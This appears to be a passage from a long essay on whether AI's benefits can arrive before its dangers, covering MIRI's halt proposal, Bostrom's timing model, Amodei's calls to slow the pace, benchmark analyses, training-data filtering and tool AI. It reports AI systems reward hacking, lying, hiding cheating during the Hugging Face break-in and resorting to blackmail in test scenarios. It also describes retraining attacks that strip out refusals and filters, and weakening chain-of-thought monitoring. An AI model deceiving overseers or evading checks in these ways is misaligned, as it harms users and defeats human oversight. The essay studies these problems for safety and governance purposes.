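*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want an international halt to its development. They think humanity could probably survive disasters caused by people misusing AI, but not a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Their argument allows for AI producing many benefits before superintelligence arrives.

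One reason Scher and colleagues give is that engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can reliably work out from them why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues also expect progress to accelerate if AI takes over AI research. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts of when that will happen range from 2028 to 2033.

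Their other evidence is that developers haven't solved what they regard as much easier problems. Users can still "jailbreak" models, which means wording a request to get something the developer trained the model to refuse. Models also "reward hack", exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the intended task, and sometimes lie to their users. The Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's agents covered up their cheating, suggests that this problem remained unsolved in 2026.

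It isn't clear that jailbreaking is an easier problem than alignment. Someone trying to trick a model can test thousands of wordings and needs only one to work, and a model could fail under that pressure without having harmful aims. Reward hacking is better evidence, because models do it when nobody is trying to make them misbehave. But even if alignment is a serious unsolved problem, what arrives first depends on how quickly alignment research and AI capabilities are each advancing, so the claim relies heavily on forecasts like the one about automated research.

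Scher and colleagues say their paper doesn't fully defend the claim. Like Yudkowsky, they think much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

### Precedents

Nuclear technology is the obvious historical example of danger coming first. Bostrom recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs, in 1933. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, but nuclear power stations didn't supply electricity until the 1950s. The American government had funded a crash programme because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Governments that feared a rival's AI might likewise fund military uses before civilian ones.

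The history of other technologies, however, suggests that benefits come first. Electricity lit homes long before anyone could attack a power grid through a computer network. Antibiotics saved many lives before resistant bacteria became a widespread problem, and companies used computers for payroll well before computer crime was a serious threat. Bostrom himself says that inventions so far have been mostly beneficial and that their overall effect has been overwhelmingly positive.

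A list like this proves little because its compiler can choose examples to suit the conclusion. Someone who knows of 20 technologies, five of which did serious harm first, can mention only those five. The compiler also decides what counts as a technology and which date to use. Doctors treated cancer with radium decades before the atomic bomb, so radioactivity seems to have brought benefits first. Computing looks more dangerous if its history starts with the wartime machines that broke codes and calculated the paths of shells.

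Survival biases the list too, since a civilisation destroyed by its own invention couldn't add that invention to it. Bostrom attributes humanity's record to luck, though Ćirković replies that luck is notoriously hard to prove. The record also depends on whose history is considered. Bostrom notes that the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. A fairer comparison would use technologies chosen by a rule fixed in advance, with the benefits and harms of each dated at the same stage.

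### Predictions

If a few people will cause mass destruction whatever the incentives, an attack should follow soon after millions of people become able to make an extremely destructive weapon easily. If tens of millions could make such a weapon for years and nobody used it, Bostrom's estimate of one willing person in a million would look too high.

If being able to check results easily drives AI progress, AI should improve faster at breaking into computers than at securing whole systems, and defenders should catch up fastest where someone builds a good automatic test. Rapid progress in a field where checking remained slow and difficult would be evidence against this explanation.

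The forecast about research is easier to test. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends repeated experiments to measure how much AI tools speed up researchers in different areas. If the forecast is right, work on efficiency and on the software that lets models act as agents should speed up first, and alignment theory should be among the last.

MIRI's researchers would expect reward hacking and deception to persist in new models despite developers' efforts to remove them. Eliminating both would undermine much of the evidence they offer, but it wouldn't refute their claim, because they expect the hardest problems to appear later. The behaviour of a superintelligence would be much stronger evidence, but if the researchers are right, people might not survive to learn from it.

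## The view that the order can be chosen

Some people think society decides much of the order through what it funds, what companies release and what the law forbids. The atomic bomb came before the nuclear power station partly because the American government paid for the bomb first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he thinks the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

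To choose the order, somebody has to know which research will make people safer. They also have to be able to speed up that research, or slow down the dangerous research, without rivals cancelling the effect.

### Speeding up protection

Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technology development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that they could influence how fast each technology developed, and so which came first. In biology, he wanted to speed up research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

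In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned the idea into advice for governments and other funders. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from technologies that reduce it, whether by making a dangerous technology safer, protecting people from it or replacing it. For example, carbon capture makes a coal-fired power station safer, a sea wall protects people from some of its effects, and solar panels can replace it. A substitute that is as good and as cheap can succeed without a ban, because customers have no reason to buy the dangerous version. Some researchers hope that AI systems that answer questions but don't act on their own could replace agents in this way.

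Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a related policy called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He welcomes fast technological progress but doesn't expect the profit motive alone to favour defence. He wants people to deliberately build protection against physical attack, disease, computer break-ins and false information, using tools such as air filters and software that programmers can prove correct. He prefers defences that work without a central authority, because an authority strong enough to control all AI could itself become a danger.

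Buterin's *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025) considers what to do if the defences aren't ready in time. He would start with legal liability and, if that were too weak, would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial-scale AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, which could approve all of them or none, so no government could exempt its own. Even a policy designed to avoid central control would therefore need somebody to decide when to restrict computing power.

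### When safety costs most

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches the long-term effects of AI, uses the term "safety tax" for how much safety work a technology needs relative to the work on its capabilities. For most technologies, the safety tax depends little on what the technology can do, since better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or sign treaties. AI can help with both, so earlier systems may change the safety tax on later ones.

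Suppose a developer needs 20 safety researchers for every 100 capabilities researchers. If AI makes the capabilities researchers ten times as productive and the safety researchers only twice as productive, the developer will need 100 safety researchers to keep up. If the gains are reversed, it will need four.

This is why Cotton-Barratt favours boosting selected applications early. AI that does safety research lowers the tax, while AI that helps companies or governments reach agreements makes them better able to bear it. Both need to be ready before the tax peaks, which he expects to happen when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. The tax should be lower before then because systems about as capable as people would struggle to gain independent power, especially if AI companies were watching for it. It should also fall once AI is strongly superintelligent, since earlier systems should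 have worked out much of how to align it. Between those stages, AI may automate some kinds of research well before others. He thinks capabilities research is more likely to be automated first, again because its feedback is clearer, though he isn't very confident in the overall picture.

Yudkowsky thinks the moderately superintelligent systems that are supposed to work out alignment could already be capable of killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt's answer depends on preparing before that stage, so he has reason to want work on safety and international agreements now.

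Companies can also do more safety work by moving staff to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September, the largest absolute increase in any of the company's major research areas. But those weeks measure effort rather than results. Meanwhile, the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

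### Moving fast, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. His "person-affecting" model counts only the interests of people who already exist.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch they would have 1,400, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at about that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

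(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

People can also wait while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *P* the risk of catastrophe, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. A year's wait removes about *kP* of risk, but some of the people who would have benefited die during it. The gain and the loss balance when

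*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *k* is about 0.105 and it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Reaching that level takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent and more than nine years from 50 per cent. Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and need not take long if it is very fast.

A fuller version of the model adds a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In one setting, the risk starts at 20 per cent and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence, is five years away. Safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate jumps to 70 per cent for 0.3 years and 25 per cent for the next year, before returning to 10 per cent. The best pause in this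 setting is 3.6 months. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best course in the model would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

The first two rows of the table show these two plans. The last two are for the same dates, but with no burst and with safety improving by 10 per cent a year throughout. The percentages follow from the paper's rates.

| Plan | Launch | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Average person's chance of living to see a successful launch |
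|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, 3.6-month pause | Year 5.3 | 8.2% | 80% |
| Top speed, 1.3-year pause | Year 1.3 | 10.5% | 87% |
| Normal speed, no burst | Year 5.3 | 11.4% | 78% |
| Top speed, no burst | Year 1.3 | 17.4% | 80% |

Moving fast adds about two percentage points of catastrophe risk, but nearly one person in ten would die of ordinary causes during the slower plan's extra four years. Without the burst, moving fast has almost no advantage. For anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the slower plan is better with or without the burst. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work and cites his own 2003 finding that it can justify very long delays.

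The order in which benefits arrive also matters in this model. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in this setting would grow from 3.6 months to 1.3 years, or to 3.2 years for people who discount the future less, because fewer people would die during the wait. A pause also works better if it depends on evidence. When people start out unsure how dangerous the system is, adding periodic safety tests to this setting lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent.

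The model assumes that the AI risk comes at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. If studying a system is dangerous, the pause adds a risk that these figures don't include.

### The calls for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

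Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones. He now believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Like Bostrom, he thinks extra time is more useful once researchers have the right systems to study. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators.

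Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would make the public wait longer for access, but it wouldn't have prevented a break-in by agents that a company was still testing.

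Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

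The claim that AI is driving its own acceleration is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than influential forecasts imply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If so, progress could stay fast without accelerating out of control. Amodei's first reason for slowing down would then be less urgent, though the break-in would still support his second.

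Words and actions have diverged since October. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before any newly trained model that advances the frontier can help improve the capabilities of later ones.

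The 14-day rule is a small example of differential technology development, because it exempts safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, says Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. It also notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

### If rivals keep going

If the leading developer pauses while the others carry on, the next one eventually catches up. So the time gained before anyone reaches a dangerous capability is

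time gained = the shorter of the pause and the lead

A company that is three months ahead gains six weeks by pausing for six weeks, but only three months by pausing for two years. Going at half speed uses up the lead more slowly but gains no more time in total. A company that isn't ahead gains nothing unless others follow its example. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself. He also says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

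The same limit applies to countries. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if all of them stopped together, they could gain at most about a year unless the lead grew or Chinese developers joined them. That is barely the low end of the extra year or two Amodei wants. He therefore supports keeping advanced chips from China and protecting models better against theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. These measures might lengthen the lead, but the *Global Times* response suggests they could also make an agreement harder to reach.

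Commercial rivals rarely hold back, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Scientists showed some restraint after the 1975 Asilomar conference on new DNA technologies, but they weren't competing for a market as large as AI's.

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practice spreads because companies compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in adopting them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this happens. But a company that leads by example also encourages others to chase its capabilities, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's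 safety standards far too low to justify that.

An agreement would need a way to measure what companies are limiting. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), Pachocki proposed on 22 November that AI developers stay below a common ceiling until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they would be.

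Companies use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing the score from its initial training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A ceiling set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pachocki wants to combine several measures for this reason.

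Restraint can also backfire even when it works. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. For example, a pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or enforcing it could require dangerous powers of surveillance and control. These risks depend on how the pause is designed, so they are a weaker objection to a company delaying its own model than to a worldwide ban.

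### Telling protective work from dangerous work

In his 2002 essay, Bostrom recommends speeding up superintelligence, among other technologies. He argues that people will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could reduce many other risks. Scher and colleagues want to stop the same technology. Whether a technology counts as protective can depend on which dangers a person fears most.

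The effect of a piece of research can also depend on how people later use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful, and so more profitable. Christiano has argued that others would soon have done similar work, and that holding such methods back creates an "overhang", a store of unused ability that could later produce a sudden jump. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. For a few years only a small circle knew the technique. Once it became public, companies trained their models to use it, which made them significantly more capable.

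Yet chain-of-thought also became a safety tool, because researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now warns that these checks may stop working as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Someone deciding in 2020 whether to fund the technique could hardly have foreseen all this.

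The problem is smaller outside AI research. Funders can be fairly confident that a vaccine factory or a better air filter protects people more than it endangers them. Sandbrink and his co-authors claim only that people can sometimes identify the right technologies early enough. A policy based on that claim can be worthwhile even if it leaves many uncertain cases alone.

### Whether speeding up now costs time later

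*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that even a small advance in capabilities now can bring catastrophe much closer, because progress compounds.

A commenter on the essay points out that this doesn't follow if growth is exponential. Suppose capability doubles every year and someone makes a discovery that raises it by 10 per cent. Every later level of capability then arrives about seven weeks sooner, whenever they made the discovery. The timing of the discovery would matter if growth sped up as capability rose, as it might if AI did more and more of the research. If the growth rate is proportional to capability and the dangerous level is still far off, a 10 per cent advance removes about 9 per cent of the remaining time, which is about 11 months if ten years remain and two months if two years remain.

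How much early acceleration shortens the time before dangerous AI arrives therefore depends on whether AI is already speeding up its own development, the question that divides Amodei and Naam. If it is, advances in capability shorten that time more the earlier they come, and Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly looks riskier. Otherwise, a little acceleration takes away little time, and using it to get better AI for safety research could be worthwhile. Buterin's air filters are a safer choice under either assumption, since they don't bring dangerous AI any closer.

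## Whether useful and dangerous capabilities can be separated

Developers can choose which capability comes first only if they can build one without the other. Yudkowsky's remark about a system that drives red cars but not blue ones implies that they can't. If the ability that lets a model design a vaccine also lets it design a pathogen, training improves both at once. Which effects people feel first would then depend on who gets access to the model and how quickly they use it. If the abilities are separate, a developer could train a model that is good at medicine and useless for weapons, and let anyone download it.

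### One score for many tests

Much of the evidence for a single general ability comes from benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 of them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

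score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores at once. This method can put two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the leading models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

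Even if a single ability determined how well models did on every task, they would still learn some tasks before others. Suppose a useful task and a harmful one both have a slope of 4, and the harmful one is 0.55 units harder. When the leading model scores 50 per cent on the useful task, it scores only 10 per cent on the harmful one, and reaching 50 per cent there takes another year. But a developer couldn't lengthen that gap by working harder on the useful task, because a breakthrough that brought the useful task forward by six months would bring the harmful one forward by six months too.

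Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number fully describes a model, though they don't believe it does. That number predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. The companies may have trained for different things.

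Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then looks for further sums that account for what remains. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as expected of a general ability. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored highly on it were good at working as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

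The essay offers two explanations for the first result. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities. These improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second result is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming agents didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. In that world, a developer could leave a dangerous ability untrained, unless customers wanted it for legitimate work.

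Researchers can't easily use correlations between benchmarks to decide between the two. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But recent models beat old ones at nearly everything, so a comparison spanning several years will produce high correlations whatever the cause. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate in the same way among children aged 4 to 14. Comparisons among models of similar age and training cost would be more informative. Researchers also disagree about the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

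### Knowledge and behaviour

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether dangerous knowledge and various safety measures rise with general capability. They scored the general capability of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, most of which measure useful skills, and compared those scores with the models' results on safety tests. About half the safety tests mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

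The table shows some of their correlations, with signs chosen so that a positive number means more capable models have more of the quality.

| Quality | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 0.88 |
| Hazardous computer security knowledge | 0.86 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Graduate-level science knowledge | 0.78 |
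| Agreeing with the user's preferred answer | 0.67 |
| Vulnerability to jailbreaks | 0.28 to 0.43 |

Hazardous knowledge was tied to general ability at least as closely as knowledge of ordinary graduate science was. These figures describe models of enormously different sizes, as companies built them by 2024. They don't show what would happen if a developer deliberately left the hazardous material out.

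Vulnerability to jailbreaks depends on how a model behaves as well as what it knows, and its link to general ability was much weaker. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between how highly users rate a model and how reliably it avoids dangerous behaviour in tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between safety and capability can depend on the choice of score. When models judged records of other agents' work, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with overall accuracy but at only 0.16 with recognising harmless records as harmless. In another test, which used fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking.

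Some of these relationships are fragile. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

A developer can make a very capable model that usually refuses to do harm. This gives people the benefits first for as long as the developer controls the model. Refusals are much weaker protection in an open-weight model, because a few hundred steps of further training are often enough to remove them. Lasting separation would require a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

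### Leaving out the hazardous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). For some of the models, they first removed text that might teach hazardous biology. They drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stronger filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training. The weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in training.

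The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in reading comprehension, common sense or knowledge outside biology. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models knowledge of hazardous biology.

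This is the clearest evidence that a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. But the models were small and much less capable than the best open-weight models of their size, and the tests measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when given it, so a model with a search tool might look up what its developer had removed. An additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text stopped the models from using information supplied this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

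Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured by the computing power needed. Because medicine is useful, the experiment also shows how easily a filter could remove a benefit. A developer who filters out hazardous facts has to give up more of a beneficial field if that field depends closely on them.

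Models built for a single science separate some abilities by design. A protein model can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but it can't run a business or break into a bank. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) examined whether filtering the training data could also separate safe biology from dangerous biology within such a model. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved just as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. For viral proteins, they improved only 36 per cent as much. The loss was large for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost zero for the family that includes influenza.

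The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Restoring the largest model's performance took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 in computing power, if the attacker already had suitable text. Finding that text might be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they were only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. Protein sequences, by contrast, are in public databases that anyone can download, so filtering them out adds little protection. Filtering should last longest where the missing data are hard to find.

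Researchers who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs may need the data on viral proteins that a filter removes. A developer could address this by producing two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. The developer can delete those parameters before publishing the model and keep a complete version for trusted users. These users would get the benefits early, while everyone else would have to wait or retrain the published model themselves. The separation would again depend partly on controlling access, because a stolen copy of the complete version would be as dangerous as an unfiltered model.

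O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data is suited to blocking precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. If so, filtering is unlikely to work for autonomy, because a model could learn persistence and planning from almost any account of people getting things done.

### Working for a long time without supervision

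METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures autonomy by a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task that an AI agent should complete half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a human expert. The tests consist of more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the task's length. One can write the curve as

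chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in 2026, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is more reliable. That doesn't mean an employer could leave Opus 4.6 alone for 12 hours and expect good work. If *β* were 1, its horizon would be 3 hours for an 80 per cent chance of success and about 7 minutes for a 99 per cent chance. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent.

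The time horizon closely follows general capability. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Newer models score higher on both measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that one ability underlies them. But there is little sign so far of models becoming much more capable while remaining unable to work alone.

Employers and attackers have similar reasons to want AI systems that can work unsupervised for long periods. Employers save the cost of watching every step, and attackers can do without accomplices, who want money and might talk to the police. Both need a system that can keep track of a plan, detect its own mistakes and try another approach when one fails. For example, an agent that learns to find another way to finish a report when a database is unavailable also learns some of the skills an intruder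 needs when a password fails.

Lack of permission is often what makes a task a crime, and the work itself may be identical to a legitimate job. Copying a company's customer records to a new server is routine maintenance if the company asked for it and theft if it didn't. Developers can train agents to check whether they have permission, but the agents remain just as able to copy the records, and someone with an open-weight model could try to remove this habit with further training.

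### AI that answers but doesn't act

Some researchers would avoid the problem by building AI that doesn't act. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. A navigation app does this when it shows a driver a route.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a more ambitious system called "Scientist AI". It would suggest theories to explain observations, and it would answer questions with an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, but it would pursue no goals in the world. They hope it would speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action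 would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

The usual objection is that agents will outcompete tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for a person, and that they can also become more intelligent by choosing what to investigate. If a job involves 100 decisions and a person needs ten minutes to consider each suggestion from a tool, the job takes nearly 17 hours of that person's time. A company whose agent does it in one hour can charge less, and its rivals will feel pressure to use agents too. According to Bengio and his co-authors, the leading AI companies are already concentrating on agents.

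The reply is that people often aren't what slows the work. If developing a drug takes ten years, mostly because of trials, spending 17 hours considering an AI system's suggestions adds very little delay. Tools could provide much of the benefit in medicine and basic science, where a good prediction or explanation is valuable by itself. They are a much worse substitute for agents in software, finance or war, where a faster rival can win. Governments could still favour tools by making companies pay for the harm their agents do, if rivals faced the same rule.

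Turning a tool into an agent may also be easy. A programmer can write a short program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step and carries it out. A tool that gives excellent advice could become a dangerous agent this way, even if its developer trained it only to answer questions. For the most capable systems, the proposal therefore needs controls on who can run them as well as a different training method.

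### Biology, computer security and autonomy

Separation is most promising in biology, because some of the hazardous knowledge comes from identifiable documents and data. A convincing test would train two versions of a model as capable as the ones scientists rely on, one with the hazardous material and one without it. Vaccine researchers would report how much worse the filtered version was for their work, while skilled attackers would try to restore the missing knowledge and record the full cost, including the cost of finding data. If the researchers lost little and the attackers had to spend millions of dollars, beneficial biology could come first even in open-weight models. If the attackers needed only a few thousand dollars, that lead would depend on controlling access to the unfiltered models and the data.

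Computer security looks harder to separate from ordinary programming. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, emphasises that Mythos Preview is "not a cyber-specific model". Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general-purpose model, matches it on a range of security benchmarks. This suggests that skill at hacking may come with skill at programming, but their developers may also have trained both models on security work. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without any security material. If that model wrote software just as well but couldn't turn flaws into working attacks, the skills would be separable. If it could still work out how to attack software by reasoning about code, filtering the training data would do little to separate them.

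For autonomy, researchers could measure an agent's time horizons on matched pairs of jobs that differ only in whether it has permission, such as copying customer records with and without authorization. A well-trained agent should have a long horizon on the permitted jobs and refuse the others. The researchers would then let outsiders retrain it. The abilities would be usefully separable if the outsiders couldn't lengthen its horizon on the forbidden jobs without spending about as much as it would cost to build a capable agent from scratch. If a few hundred training steps made the two horizons equal, anyone who could obtain and retrain a good autonomous agent would have access to harmful autonomy.

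## How long AI's benefits take to reach people

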